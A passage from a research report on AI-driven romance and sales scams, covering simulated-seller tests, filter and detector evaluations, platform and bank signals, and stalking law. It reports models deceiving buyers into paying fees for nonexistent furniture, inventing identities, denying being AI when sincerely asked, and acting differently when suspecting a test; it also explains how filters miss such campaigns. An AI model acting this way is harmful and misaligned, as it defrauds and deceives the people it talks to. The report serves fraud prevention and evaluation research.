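| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 |

Opus and GPT refused about equally often, but buyers lost money to GPT more than three times as often as to Opus. Opus usually stayed in the conversation and let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived. This is a good reason to score what happens to the target as well as what the model refuses to do. Opus's result is less reassuring for romance-baiting, where a person takes over before anyone mentions money, so the model may have no chance to be honest about payment.

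Closed models did worse here than in *Cheap Date?*, where they generally stopped before asking for a bank transfer. This may be partly because a delivery fee looks more ordinary than a new online lover's request for money.

Three of the four buyers paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller played along. The guarded buyer, who wanted some sign that the seller was someone who could be traced, paid in 21%. Some sellers got past this buyer by inventing a name or a phone number. Kimi gave a number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. That result mostly reflects how Squire wrote the role, because the buyer's instructions said that a phone number would be reassuring enough, whereas a real buyer might have called it.

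In 472 conversations, the seller identified the arrangement as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these and paid in the other 133. Sonnet, for instance, reasoned that the fee was plausible and that "I do intend to deliver". In Squire's interpretation, the models checked whether they were being honest, when they should have checked what the buyer stood to lose.

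On a more charitable reading, a model that took the delivery fee hadn't clearly agreed to steal it, because the seller's instructions left out the fact that the furniture didn't exist. The instructions to discourage collection and get the money first ought to raise suspicion, but honest people also charge for delivery. This distinction makes no difference to the buyer, since a real scammer would leave out the same fact, but it matters for judging whether a model will knowingly commit fraud.

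This flaw is worse in some other tests. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving models, examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios. In 27 of them, at least one version left out the fact that would have made the request dishonest. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation, but the text doesn't say that the donation was never made.

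### Problems with simulated victims

Researchers often use simulated targets because they are cheap and nobody gets hurt. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 dialogues between a model playing a scammer and a model playing a victim. A sample that large leaves little random error, but it can't correct for any consistent difference between models and people.

Squire's buyers, for example, sometimes ignored warnings about scams, as people do, but for a different reason. Developers train models to distrust text that tries to change their instructions midway, because attackers hide commands in web pages and emails. When the seller, played by Muse, stopped its pitch to warn that the offer looked like a scam, the buyer, also played by Muse, sometimes mistook the warning for such an attack and ignored it. In one conversation, the seller then resumed its pitch and the buyer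 paid.

Google DeepMind's persuasion trial allows a more direct comparison because the model talked to both people and simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues report that it used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated participants. They think this was probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from people.

Models may also work out that they are in a test. In 90 of the 934 conversations where Squire could read the seller's reasoning, the seller mentioned that the situation might be staged, sometimes because a payment address ended in "example.com". Kimi voiced suspicion in 32 conversations and failed to get paid in only 21, so it still took the money in at least 11 where it suspected a test. If suspicion made models behave better in other conversations, the results would make them look better than they are.

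A good score on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will do on the next. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the ranking of models from most to least manipulative changed from task to task. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models as agents in professional work and found that all of them deceived more when given an inducement, most of all in long interactions. Some models that had been fairly honest without an inducement dropped below models they had beaten. Neither study is about scams, but this variation could help a scam operator, who can try several models and keep whichever one cooperates, while a developer has to worry about every task and inducement.

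### Why friendly messages are hard to refuse

A romance-baiting operator needs hundreds of messages like "I'm glad you slept better, how did the meeting go?" before anyone mentions money. The same message is harmless from a friend, or from a companion app whose user knows it is software. A request for a bomb recipe is dangerous whoever sends it, but to refuse to write this message, a model would need information about whether the recipient believes they are talking to a human and what the operator plans to do weeks later.

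Gressel and colleagues tested whether the commercial content filters developers use to screen messages could detect such conversations. For ethical reasons they couldn't send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering contact and trust-building. Three specialists in these scams checked a random 40% of the dialogues for realism. The team then ran every message through three filters.

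Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues, compared with 97.6% of a set of tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. Both look mainly for abusive language. Every romance-baiting dialogue that the three filters flagged was flagged because of an innocent message. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed a line about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

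Dialogues written by a model may well be cleaner than those written by an exhausted worker on a night shift, so filters might catch a few more of the workers' dialogues. Improving these filters would still help little, because they judge one message at a time and nearly every message is harmless on its own.

A model that reads the whole conversation has more evidence of the user's intent. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a model refused a question about gathering information discreetly because, according to its reasoning, the sequence of questions "strongly indicates malicious intent". When the testers ran the same conversation again, the model supplied technical details and only noted that they could be misused. A long scam may never produce a suspicious sequence, because the operator can describe the job as companionship from the start and keep the investment hidden from the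 model.

Developers could have their models refuse instructions to hide the automation and deflect video calls, like those the dating-app studio gave, and still let them role-play. Having models refuse to play any human character with a hidden purpose would stop some fraud, but also a good deal of fiction, games and training exercises.

### Denying being an AI

Developers generally say their models should admit to being AI when someone asks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 do. They gave each model the persona from their week-long trial and told it not to reveal that it was an AI. They then asked each model five plain questions, 20 times each. Some asked if it was a bot, and another said that the person wasn't comfortable talking to an AI posing as a human. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

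Each model admitted to being an AI in none of 100 tests, so the true rate of admission is very unlikely to be above about 3%, at least for these questions and this persona. A denial is therefore worthless as evidence to a target, because an honest person and a model instructed to play this persona would both deny being an AI.

Those models are old now, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. Claude kept to its personas on the dating apps in the spring of 2026, even with users in distress, but Anthropic doesn't report how often a user sincerely asked whether the persona was a person. In Squire's test, models from late 2026 invented names and phone numbers to look like real sellers, but no buyer was instructed to ask about AI. Recent models will evidently still pass themselves off as people. This evidence doesn't show whether they would still deny being AI every time, but a developer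 could find out in an afternoon by repeating the 300 questions.

An honest answer is useful only if the model gives it even when the operator has instructed it not to. In a hosted model, the developer can give a sincere question from the person in the conversation priority over an order to stay in character. With an open-weight model, the operator can train the behaviour away, or use other software to delete the admission before it reaches the target.

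### What developers test before release

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card, or model card. OpenAI's cards have included MakeMePay, a test described by Squire. One model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model, which has been told that it has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. The score combines how often the second model pays with how much it gives. The test measures skill at persuasion, because the first model is explicitly told to con the second. Since the victim is a model, and the money was just given to it, the score can't be used to predict what people would do with their own money.

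Google based the manipulation results in its Gemini 3 Pro model card on tests with people. Akbulut and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The third read cards that argued for one side.

In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two. On health, people who talked to the model told not to deceive were less likely than the card readers to become surer of a view they already leaned towards. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A developer therefore can't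 rely on counting manipulative phrases, or on testing in one country.

All of these participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they could finish after five exchanges. The trial is good evidence on how a chatbot persuades people in one sitting when they know what it is, but it wasn't designed to measure what a false friend can do over two months.

Test results matter most when a company has promised to act on them. The large developers have safety frameworks, documents that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions they will take if a model develops them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion among these capabilities.

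OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to track persuasion alongside areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Romance-baiting would probably not qualify, because even the $75 billion traced through scam-linked accounts is below that threshold, and no single model was responsible for it.

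Investigations of misuse catch people, as OpenAI's reports on Cambodian scams show. But they begin only after a model is on sale and someone has misused it, so they are a poor substitute for knowing beforehand how much easier a new model will make this kind of fraud.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The harm again has to reach a severe scale. Anthropic had left persuasion out of its 2024 policy, saying that nobody yet understood it well enough to make commitments about it.

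A threshold for persuasive power may miss the main danger. A model no more persuasive than an ordinary worker in a scam compound would fall below almost any such threshold, but it could still do great damage if it could run around the clock for a few cents per conversation. For fraud, a developer would learn more by measuring what it costs to deceive one moderately careful person, including any human help required, and tracking how that figure changes from model to model.

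### What a better test would need

No published test comes close to simulating a whole campaign. A test that did would run for weeks and include the less compliant targets and account bans that *Cheap Date?* recommends. Some targets would ask for a video call, look up the company or tell a daughter about the new boyfriend, and the agent would have to keep its story consistent across text, email and a website. Another team would act as the platform and decide when to close accounts.

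Researchers could do much of this without deceiving anyone. Staff or actors who know about the test could play the targets, using pretend money and following instructions to behave as real victims and sceptics have behaved. They would judge a clumsy excuse better than a model does. If researchers use simulated targets, they should at least have one fixed model play all of them. Squire had each model play its own buyer, so, as she acknowledges, she couldn't tell a skilful seller from a gullible buyer.

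People who know they are being tested can't show how many unsuspecting strangers would pay, and a trial on strangers would have to be large. If one target in a hundred would hand over money, a study with 22 participants, the number in the week-long trust experiment, would have an 80% chance of recording no payments. For a 95% chance of recording at least one, researchers would have to deceive about 300 people for weeks each.

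Researchers cannot take participants' real savings, and the ethics boards that have allowed deception have set narrow limits. Gressel and colleagues had to show that the risk was no greater than in everyday messaging, and that telling participants the truth beforehand would have ruined the experiment. They screened volunteers for severe distress, used software to flag alarming words and had a person read the chats twice a day. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, charities and food supplements in their study. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining this and had to take a quiz on it.

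These precautions also remove much of what makes real campaigns work. Responsible researchers turn away people in acute distress, who are the sort of people operators look for. The debriefing can also hurt participants, even after only a week of friendly messages about food and hobbies. One participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Researchers could instead ask volunteers to agree to be deceived at some point in the next six months, without telling them when or how. The volunteers might half forget the agreement, which would make their reactions more natural. They would probably be warier than most people for the first few weeks, and some might suspect an innocent new acquaintance. The researchers would still have to stop well before the stage at which victims lose their savings, so evidence about that stage will have to come from records of real cases.

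## Signals that reveal a campaign to platforms, AI providers and banks

Most campaigns leave traces with several companies. Jean Booth met Donnie on Match and heard from him on WhatsApp, and her $90,000 presumably passed through at least one bank or payment company. Match could see how the conversation began. WhatsApp could see how often they wrote but not what they said, because it encrypts messages end to end. The bank or payment company could see where the money went. Her family and friends, who all warned her, probably understood what was happening better than any of these companies.

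### What each party can see

Each party can look for different signals, and some of these disappear when a single AI agent writes slowly to a single person.

| Who | What they can see | What remains with one slow agent and one target |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Instructions, conversations, linked accounts, repeated personas, constant traffic | The instructions and the conversation |
| Dating or messaging platform | Account age, shared devices, number of people contacted, any unencrypted messages | A new or bought account, and an early request to move to another app |
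| Phone | Calls and texts from unknown numbers | The words themselves, if software on the phone checks them |
| Bank | New payees, unusual transfers, suspicious receiving accounts | All of these, once the target starts to pay |
| Family | Secrecy, changed habits, a partner nobody has met | All of these, unless the target hides them |

An AI provider can compare its customers' accounts. The Chinese dating-app studio ran its personas through many throwaway accounts. Most were linked to proxy networks, which open accounts in bulk and relay other people's requests. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts, so it can close some of them without knowing what they are used for.

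Resellers also make the evidence harder to interpret. In a separate investigation into virus research, Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Heavy traffic from such an account doesn't show that any one customer is running an agent. Another platform in the same investigation used a service that kept no record of its requests, and the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban. OpenAI (2025) reported that the groups it bans increasingly use several AI models, so one company might see the profile pictures and another the messages.

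A dating or messaging platform can measure fan-out, the number of different people one account or operator contacts. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who approached almost 1,700 people a day, would stand out even with his approaches spread over dozens of profiles. But according to Meta, scam groups are moving from high-volume schemes to more targeted ones (Axios, *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts*, 2026), which makes fan-out less useful.

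Meta (2026) is testing a Facebook warning about friend requests from accounts that share few friends with the user or list a different country as their location. The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook* also mentions a recent joining date. Account age is a weak signal, though. Spokoyny and colleagues used Chatterbox, their system for posing as a victim, to engage scammers whose accounts had a median age of 60 days. Only a tenth were less than about 18 days old, so a warning about accounts under a month old would have missed more than half. The median account followed 304 others and had 18 followers, which is suspicious but also fits a shy person who joined recently. Many immigrants also have few shared friends and a foreign location.

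A bank may notice when a customer adds a new payee, sends far more than usual or empties a savings account. The bank that receives the money may notice a mule account, which receives payments from unconnected people and quickly moves the money on. Neither bank sees much if the victim buys cryptocurrency first, because her payment then goes to an account in her own name at a well-known exchange.

Relatives notice things that companies don't record, such as a sudden interest in trading or a boyfriend who always cancels plans to meet. They also know what is normal for the target. But they can only act on what the target lets them see, and operators often encourage secrecy.

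### When one agent writes slowly to one person

When an operator contacts one person from one account, there are no other recipients to count and no repeated opening message to match. An agent that answers after a few minutes and stays silent at night also looks much like a person. Chatterbox ran 37 fake personas on social media in roughly this way, and thousands of scammers believed they were real.

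The signals that remain come from things the operator can't easily do without. He needs an account, a reason not to meet and, if he wants money, somewhere to receive it. An operator running a thousand slow conversations may use a different account for each but send all the victims to the same trading website or the same few mule accounts. Keeping everything separate is expensive because a bought identity costs far more than a conversation.

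Payments by the target are probably the strongest signal, but they come late, and some campaigns never involve one. A stalker may want only to frighten his target. A fake consultancy recruiting for an intelligence service pays the target, so her bank sees modest income from a stranger that looks like freelance earnings.

### Why message filters find nothing

Commercial content filters don't use this information about accounts or payments. In the test by Gressel and colleagues, the filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google correctly detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues, and every message they flagged was innocent.

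The dialogues had 30 to 50 turns a day, or about 280 in a week. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged any single turn. If mistakes occurred at random, OpenAI's filter would have reached its 18.8% by wrongly flagging only about one turn in 1,300. A tiny error rate per message can therefore affect a large share of long conversations.

Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, did much better on scams recognizable from their wording, flagging 75.6% of a set of e-commerce scams in which someone pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back. Romance-baiting operators mostly avoid that kind of pressure while they build trust. When Spokoyny and colleagues had a model classify the tactics in Chatterbox's conversations with actual scammers, it found attempts to be liked in 95.7% and appeals to scarcity or urgency in only 6.7%. These findings support the results of the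 filter test, which had to use dialogues written by GPT-4.1.

### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend looking at how a conversation develops, for example whether it becomes intimate very quickly and then turns to money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that takes a similar approach. After the first three messages, a language model summarises the conversation, including who the sender claims to be and who they seem to be. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the risk looks high. Another model reads the summary and recent messages and decides whether a scam is developing. Other parts of the system check links, phone numbers and email addresses.

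The researchers tested it on 128 scam conversations of eight kinds and 150 ordinary ones, then on 83 long romance frauds. They also tried simpler methods using the same underlying model:

| What the detector used | Scams found, eight kinds | False alarms, ordinary chats | Romance frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 25.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
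| The whole transcript at once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| A running summary, with all checks | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

Memory helps detection. The romance frauds had a median length of 469 messages, and the evidence was often far from the end. The full system issued its first alert at a median of six messages.

Such early detection is impressive but also a reason for caution, because six messages contain little to distinguish a fraudster from a keen stranger unless the fraudster is playing a stock character. The romance frauds featured supposed military officers, oil workers and celebrities, whom a model may recognise from the many published warnings about them. A fraudster playing a less familiar character, such as a dental nurse from Leeds, might go undetected for longer. The romance set also contained no innocent conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored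 100% on it.

The ordinary chats came mostly from general dialogue collections and were short, with a median of eight messages. The team therefore wrote 76 harder examples, such as a harmless wrong number or a relative who really did need money. The system wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%), including two of the ten wrong-number chats. Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in use, but with so few examples, the true rate for such chats could be as high as 14.5%.

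Long friendships would probably cause more trouble because the system would check them so many times. It would check a 469-message conversation more than 90 times, even if the conversation never looked risky. If each check had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm, independent of the others, the system would flag about 9% of innocent conversations of that length.

One of the two scams it missed was a romance-baiting conversation that read like a chat between friends and never reached a request for money, a link or a secret. An operator who waits two months before mentioning money would produce weeks of similar text.

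*Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five models as live defenders that could step in during a conversation, and their results differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of 240 scam conversations and in one of 60 legitimate ones. GPT-4o wrongly intervened in 12 of the 60 legitimate conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in 19. Qwen2.5-7B, also small, didn't intervene in any of the scams. The small models' poor results are a problem for privacy, because a phone can run only a fairly small model, and using a larger one usually requires sending the conversation to a server.

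A bank or relative would also want to know how far along a scam is and how soon the scammer is likely to ask for money. *PreScam* (2026) is a benchmark for using the early part of a conversation to predict how a scam will progress.

### One hundred campaigns in a million conversations

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when campaigns are rare. Suppose a platform carries a million conversations and 100 of them are campaigns. A detector catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

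| | Campaigns | Innocent conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or one in 112, are correct. At the 2.7% false-alarm rate that Adnan and colleagues measured on ordinary chats, there would be about 27,000 false alarms.

For half of the alerts to be right, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 innocent conversations. To show this accuracy with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to run it on more than 30,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm. Tests on 60 or 150 conversations are far too small. The method that read only the last six messages made no mistakes on 150 ordinary chats, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%, or 20,000 false alarms per million innocent conversations.

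Whether 10,089 alerts are too many depends on how the platform responds to them. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the platform would need about 1,700 hours of work, or 19 hours for every campaign found. That might be worth paying for if a typical victim would otherwise lose $40,000, but strangers would also read nearly 10,000 innocent people's private conversations. A warning that only the user sees is much less intrusive, but people who get many false warnings learn to ignore them. Automatically closing the accounts would cut off about 111 innocent conversations for each campaign stopped.

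A larger share of alerts would be right if the platform waited until someone asked for money. Suppose 1,000 conversations reach that point, including all 100 campaigns. The same detector would flag 90 campaigns and nine innocent conversations, so 91% of the alerts would be right. But by then the target may have spent months talking to the persona and be ready to dismiss the warning, and some victims may already have paid. The platform would make better use of the detector by giving a gentle warning early on and a firm one when money comes up, instead of a single warning with one threshold.

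### What Chatterbox collected

Transcripts of long scams are scarce because victims rarely publish them and researchers can't spend weeks talking to hundreds of scammers. A team at the University of California, San Diego, built Chatterbox, a system that talks to scammers for them. Its fictional personas had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, where they liked and reposted popular content until scammers messaged them.

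When a scammer suggested moving to another app, the persona asked which ones he used, then made excuses for accepting only WhatsApp. This way it learned about several of his accounts while using only one. Similarly, it acted interested but inexperienced and had trouble with whatever payment method he proposed, which encouraged him to offer another.

Scammers asked to change platforms in 63.4% of the conversations. Spokoyny and colleagues give a median of 11 messages before this request in one place and 24 in another, but both figures are well before money usually came up. Cryptocurrency addresses, when they appeared, came after a median of 74 messages. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* describes a similar project at BeeSafe AI, which followed more than 1,000 conversations. About two-thirds of those scammers wanted to switch platforms after around 25 exchanges, and they asked for money after around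 60.

An early request to move to another channel is therefore a useful warning sign, and the original platform may be able to see it. It is far from proof, because many people on dating apps exchange phone numbers within a day or two. The request also signals that the platform will soon lose access to the conversation.

The most useful things Chatterbox collected were details that scammers use with more than one victim. In 16.9% of all conversations, and 36.9% of those that moved to WhatsApp, it obtained something like a link, an email address or a payment account. Defenders could use each in a different way:

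- Banks and payment companies can investigate the receiving accounts and hold further transfers to them.
- Cryptocurrency exchanges can warn customers before they send money to a reported address.
- Browsers and app stores can block fake trading sites and apps.
- Messaging companies can look for other accounts linked to a reported phone number.

Most conversations produced nothing to block. Cryptocurrency addresses turned up in 2.9% of them and accounts on the payment service Cash App in 3.7%. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports better results from a system that sent the first message to known scammers. Over five months and more than 2,600 engagements, the disclosure rate for information such as mule accounts was about 32%, although fewer than half of the scammers answered the opening message. Neither study measured how much money victims would have sent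 to the accounts it found.

Systems that pose as victims, such as Chatterbox, can find only operators who are willing to talk to anybody. They will miss a man who wants to punish his former wife, because he won't contact an invented software engineer. They also waste human scammers' time, but this advantage disappears if operators automate, because an agent can talk to Chatterbox for weeks at a cost of cents. According to Ariana Mirian of BeeSafe AI, most of the scammers were still human in August 2026.

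### Sharing signals between companies

A tip from one company can help another find a group it has missed. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the scam network in Poipet, and OpenAI then passed what it found to other companies and the authorities. *Scam operations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta shared information with each other and that this contributed to further bans.

That shows that sharing information helps find accounts, but it is much harder to tell how many people it saves from losing money, because operators come back. Meta says it removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to criminal scam centres in 2025. If each had cost $85 to replace, the total would have been more than $900 million, so most must have been far cheaper than the bought identities that insiders described. After WhatsApp banned one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers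 told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Removing an account may do little for someone who is already talking to the persona elsewhere, unless the platform also tells that person why it removed the account.

Combining weak signals can greatly reduce false alarms. If half of the real campaigns and 1% of the innocent conversations among the 10,089 alerts in the earlier example also involved a large payment to a new payee, a bank and a platform that compared their records would be left with 45 campaigns and about 100 innocent conversations. Nearly a third of the remaining alerts would be correct, up from less than 1%, but the companies would miss the other 45 campaigns.

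The example is too optimistic because it treats the two signals as unrelated among innocent people. A couple who met online and are about to rent a flat together will produce both. Sharing can also spread a mistake. If a dating app wrongly bans someone, she loses a way to meet people, but if her bank acts on the same report, she may be unable to pay her rent. It is better to share a reported wallet address or mule account than a suspicion about a person, because it reveals little about anyone's private life and the receiving company can check it against its own records.

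### Warnings on the phone

Software on the phone can examine a conversation without sending it anywhere. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* states that its call detector processes audio on the device and stores no recording or transcript. Users have to switch it on. The detector examines only calls that might be scams and never calls with saved contacts, according to *Staying One Step Ahead*. Google's text-message detector checks messages from unknown senders, according to *Android Security*.

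These limits protect privacy and probably prevent many false alarms, but they also mean the software mainly covers the contact stage. A target who has talked to "Daniel" for a week has very likely saved his number, and the conversation has probably moved to another app.

Google (2025) cites a survey of 5,000 smartphone users in the United States, India and Brazil, in which Android users reported getting fewer scam texts than iPhone users. The survey relied on what people noticed and remembered, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. It did not measure whether warnings stopped anyone from sending money.

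Research on live calls has similar gaps. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that software could make useful predictions before a call ended, but the English test used scripted conversations and synthetic speech. The paper recommends using these predictions to prompt a review, not to block calls automatically.

Meta's Messenger shows a warning if a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, and asks whether the user wants to share recent messages for an AI review. People already seek this kind of help themselves. OpenAI says they use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Comparing the number of uses doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because a scammer may need hundreds of messages to complete a scam that a person may need only one answer to escape. People also won't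 ask for help unless they are suspicious, or at least willing to be.

A detector for long campaigns would have to keep a record of what the user and a new contact have said over months. Even if that record never left her phone, it would be useful to an abusive partner who could unlock the phone, much as the messages copied by stalkerware are. The software should store as little as it can and let her delete the record.

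### Identity checks and payment delays

Face checks have the largest measured effect. By October 2025 Tinder required new users in California and seven countries to record a short video selfie. Software checks that a live person is present, compares the face with the profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) reports that users' exposure to potential bad actors fell by more than 60% and reports of them fell by more than 40%.

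Match Group, which owns Tinder, chose the measures. The figures also reflect other safety changes made alongside the face checks, and the bad actors include spammers and crude bots as well as people running long scams. A scammer using a stolen photograph should find the check hard to pass, but a hired stand-in can pass it with her own face. The search for duplicate faces would at least make it harder for her to be the face of dozens of accounts.

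Tinder deletes the video but keeps an encrypted map of the face. Many people will accept that on a dating app, where they have already posted photographs. Requiring the same check for every messaging account would be much more harmful, since dissidents and people hiding from a violent partner may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

A bank can delay a payment and contact the customer. This works only if something changes while she waits, such as her daughter finding out or the persona becoming so insistent that she grows suspicious. A day's delay would have been awkward for Donnie, who claimed to be stranded at an airport, but would hardly matter to a persona offering an investment that pays out next month. A customer may also lie about the purpose of the payment, as the AARP writer did when telling a financial adviser that the money was for a car. A bank employee will therefore learn more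 by asking whether she has ever met the person than by asking what the payment is for.

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 suspicious payments for a day and 50 of them are going to scammers. If half of those 50 customers change their minds, the delay stops 25 scam payments and makes 950 honest people wait. Most of them would probably forgive the delay, though someone completing a house purchase might not. Refusing all 1,000 payments would stop another 25 scam payments at first, but it would harm honest customers far more, and determined victims could try another bank. To judge a real delay, a bank would have to count the money people decided not to send, subtract what they later sent by another route, and compare the result with the honest payments it held up.

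### When the model runs on the operator's own machine

An operator who uses an open-weight model may still rent computing power from a hosting company, as the Chatterbox team did. That company processed the conversations and could have checked them for the same signs that OpenAI or Anthropic would.

If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, no AI company sees the instructions to hide the automation or the notes on the target's fears. No provider can refuse the request, notice that forty personas share one memory, or exchange tips with WhatsApp. Police might find the instructions, notes and shared memory if they seize the machine, but something else has to lead them to it first.

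Platforms can still see the account and banks can still see the payment, but neither can be sure that software wrote the messages. OpenAI found scammers telling ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its writing, apparently because people had come to see them as a sign of AI. Scammers could probably evade any test based on writing style in the same way, and such a test would also flag honest people who use AI to improve their English.

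If the operator also uses an encrypted messaging app, the conversation can normally be read only on his equipment and the target's phone. To judge the persona's messages, a defender then needs software on the target's phone or must rely on her to show them to someone.

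## Legal remedies: prosecution, court orders and recovery of losses

A victim may want the contact stopped, the operator imprisoned or her money returned. A court can't restrain or imprison someone it can't identify, and an operator who writes from bought accounts and runs a model on his own machine is hard to identify. But a bank can refund a payment even if nobody ever learns who received it.

### Ordering someone to stop

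In the United States, victims mostly get protective orders from state courts. A judge can often issue a temporary order quickly based on the victim's account, then hold a hearing where the accused can respond. An order may ban all contact, including contact through friends or under a false name. Some orders cover only a partner, relative or housemate, but many states have another kind that covers stalking by anyone. Breaching an order is usually a crime, and under federal law, stalking someone in breach of an order carries at least one year in prison.

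In England and Wales, the police can ask a magistrate for a stalking protection order without waiting for a conviction. The victim can also apply for an injunction under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* and claim damages for anxiety and financial loss. Anyone who breaches either order without a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison. A court can also restrain a defendant it has just acquitted if the victim still needs protection.

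These orders mostly forbid a person from doing certain things, but an agent he has already started will keep running until he turns it off. A victim's lawyer should therefore also ask the judge to order him to shut down any automated accounts. Stalking protection orders can include such requirements.

A victim who doesn't know who is sending the messages can sue an unnamed defendant in many American courts and ask for permission to subpoena account records from the platform. The records may lead to a home internet connection, such as an ex-husband's, or only to a rented server abroad. Even an identified defendant may disobey a court order. Brett Dadig violated the orders that two women had against him, and a syndicate in Myanmar would have no reason to obey one.

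### What counts as stalking

The federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, covers stalking by mail, phone or internet. Under the official text on govinfo, the stalker must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put her under surveillance for one of those purposes. Under the emotional distress clause, set out in Casemine's *18 U.S.C. § 2261A*, prosecutors don't have to prove that the victim feared for her life.

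| | US federal statute | Harassment Act in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Two or more acts with a continuing purpose | Conduct on at least two occasions |
| State of mind | Intent to harm, harass or intimidate | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was harassment |
| Effect on the victim | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial distress that he caused, attempted or should have expected | Alarm or distress; the gravest offences need fear of violence on two occasions, or serious distress that disrupts daily life |
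| Usual maximum sentence | Five years, more if the victim is badly hurt | Six months for basic harassment, ten years for the gravest offences |

The textbook chapter *Protection from harassment or stalking* says that the basic English prohibition on harassment requires no ulterior intent. But courts expect more than irritating behaviour. Humphreys' *Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (PHA)* quotes a judgment requiring the conduct to be "oppressive and unacceptable" and serious enough to be criminal, even when the victim is only suing for damages. In Scotland, a single incident can support a civil claim if it amounts to domestic abuse.

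Stalking laws are hard to apply to a deception that the target enjoys. Suppose a man poses online as his ex-wife's kind new friend to find out where she goes. The English Act lists contacting someone by any means and monitoring their online communications as behaviour associated with stalking. But it also requires harassment, which may be hard to show while she believes the friend is real and feels no alarm. American prosecutors could argue that he should have expected her to be distressed when she found out.

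### When the agent chose what to do

Software can't be a defendant, so prosecutors have to attribute an agent's messages to a person. This should be fairly easy if a man tells an agent to frighten his ex-wife and leaves the details to it. He intended to harass her, and all the messages serve that purpose. Under another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had. The man needn't have known which of her colleagues the agent would write to.

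Suppose a man tells an AI agent to win back his former partner, and it sends her 300 messages and contacts her sister. An American prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to harass or intimidate her, and his instruction suggests that he didn't. The case becomes much stronger if she wrote "leave me alone" and he read it but left the agent running.

In England, the prosecution would only have to show that a reasonable person with the same information as the defendant would have recognised the messages as harassment. This standard suits cases involving agents better, but it may help a defendant who never opened the agent's log, because he could argue that he didn't have the information. A court might answer that the log was on his own computer, or that anyone who directs software at a woman who has left him ought to know what could happen. No reported judgment appears to have settled the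 point.

The English Act also makes people responsible for harassment they help or encourage another person to commit. That provision refers to a person's conduct, so it doesn't obviously cover an AI agent's. A judge would more likely treat the agent as a tool, like a machine that dials the victim's number all night.

Prosecuting threats in the United States raises a further difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must prove the speaker was at least reckless about whether people would take the words as a threat. An operator who keeps an agent running after learning that it has threatened someone would probably count as reckless, but one who is surprised by its first threat might not.

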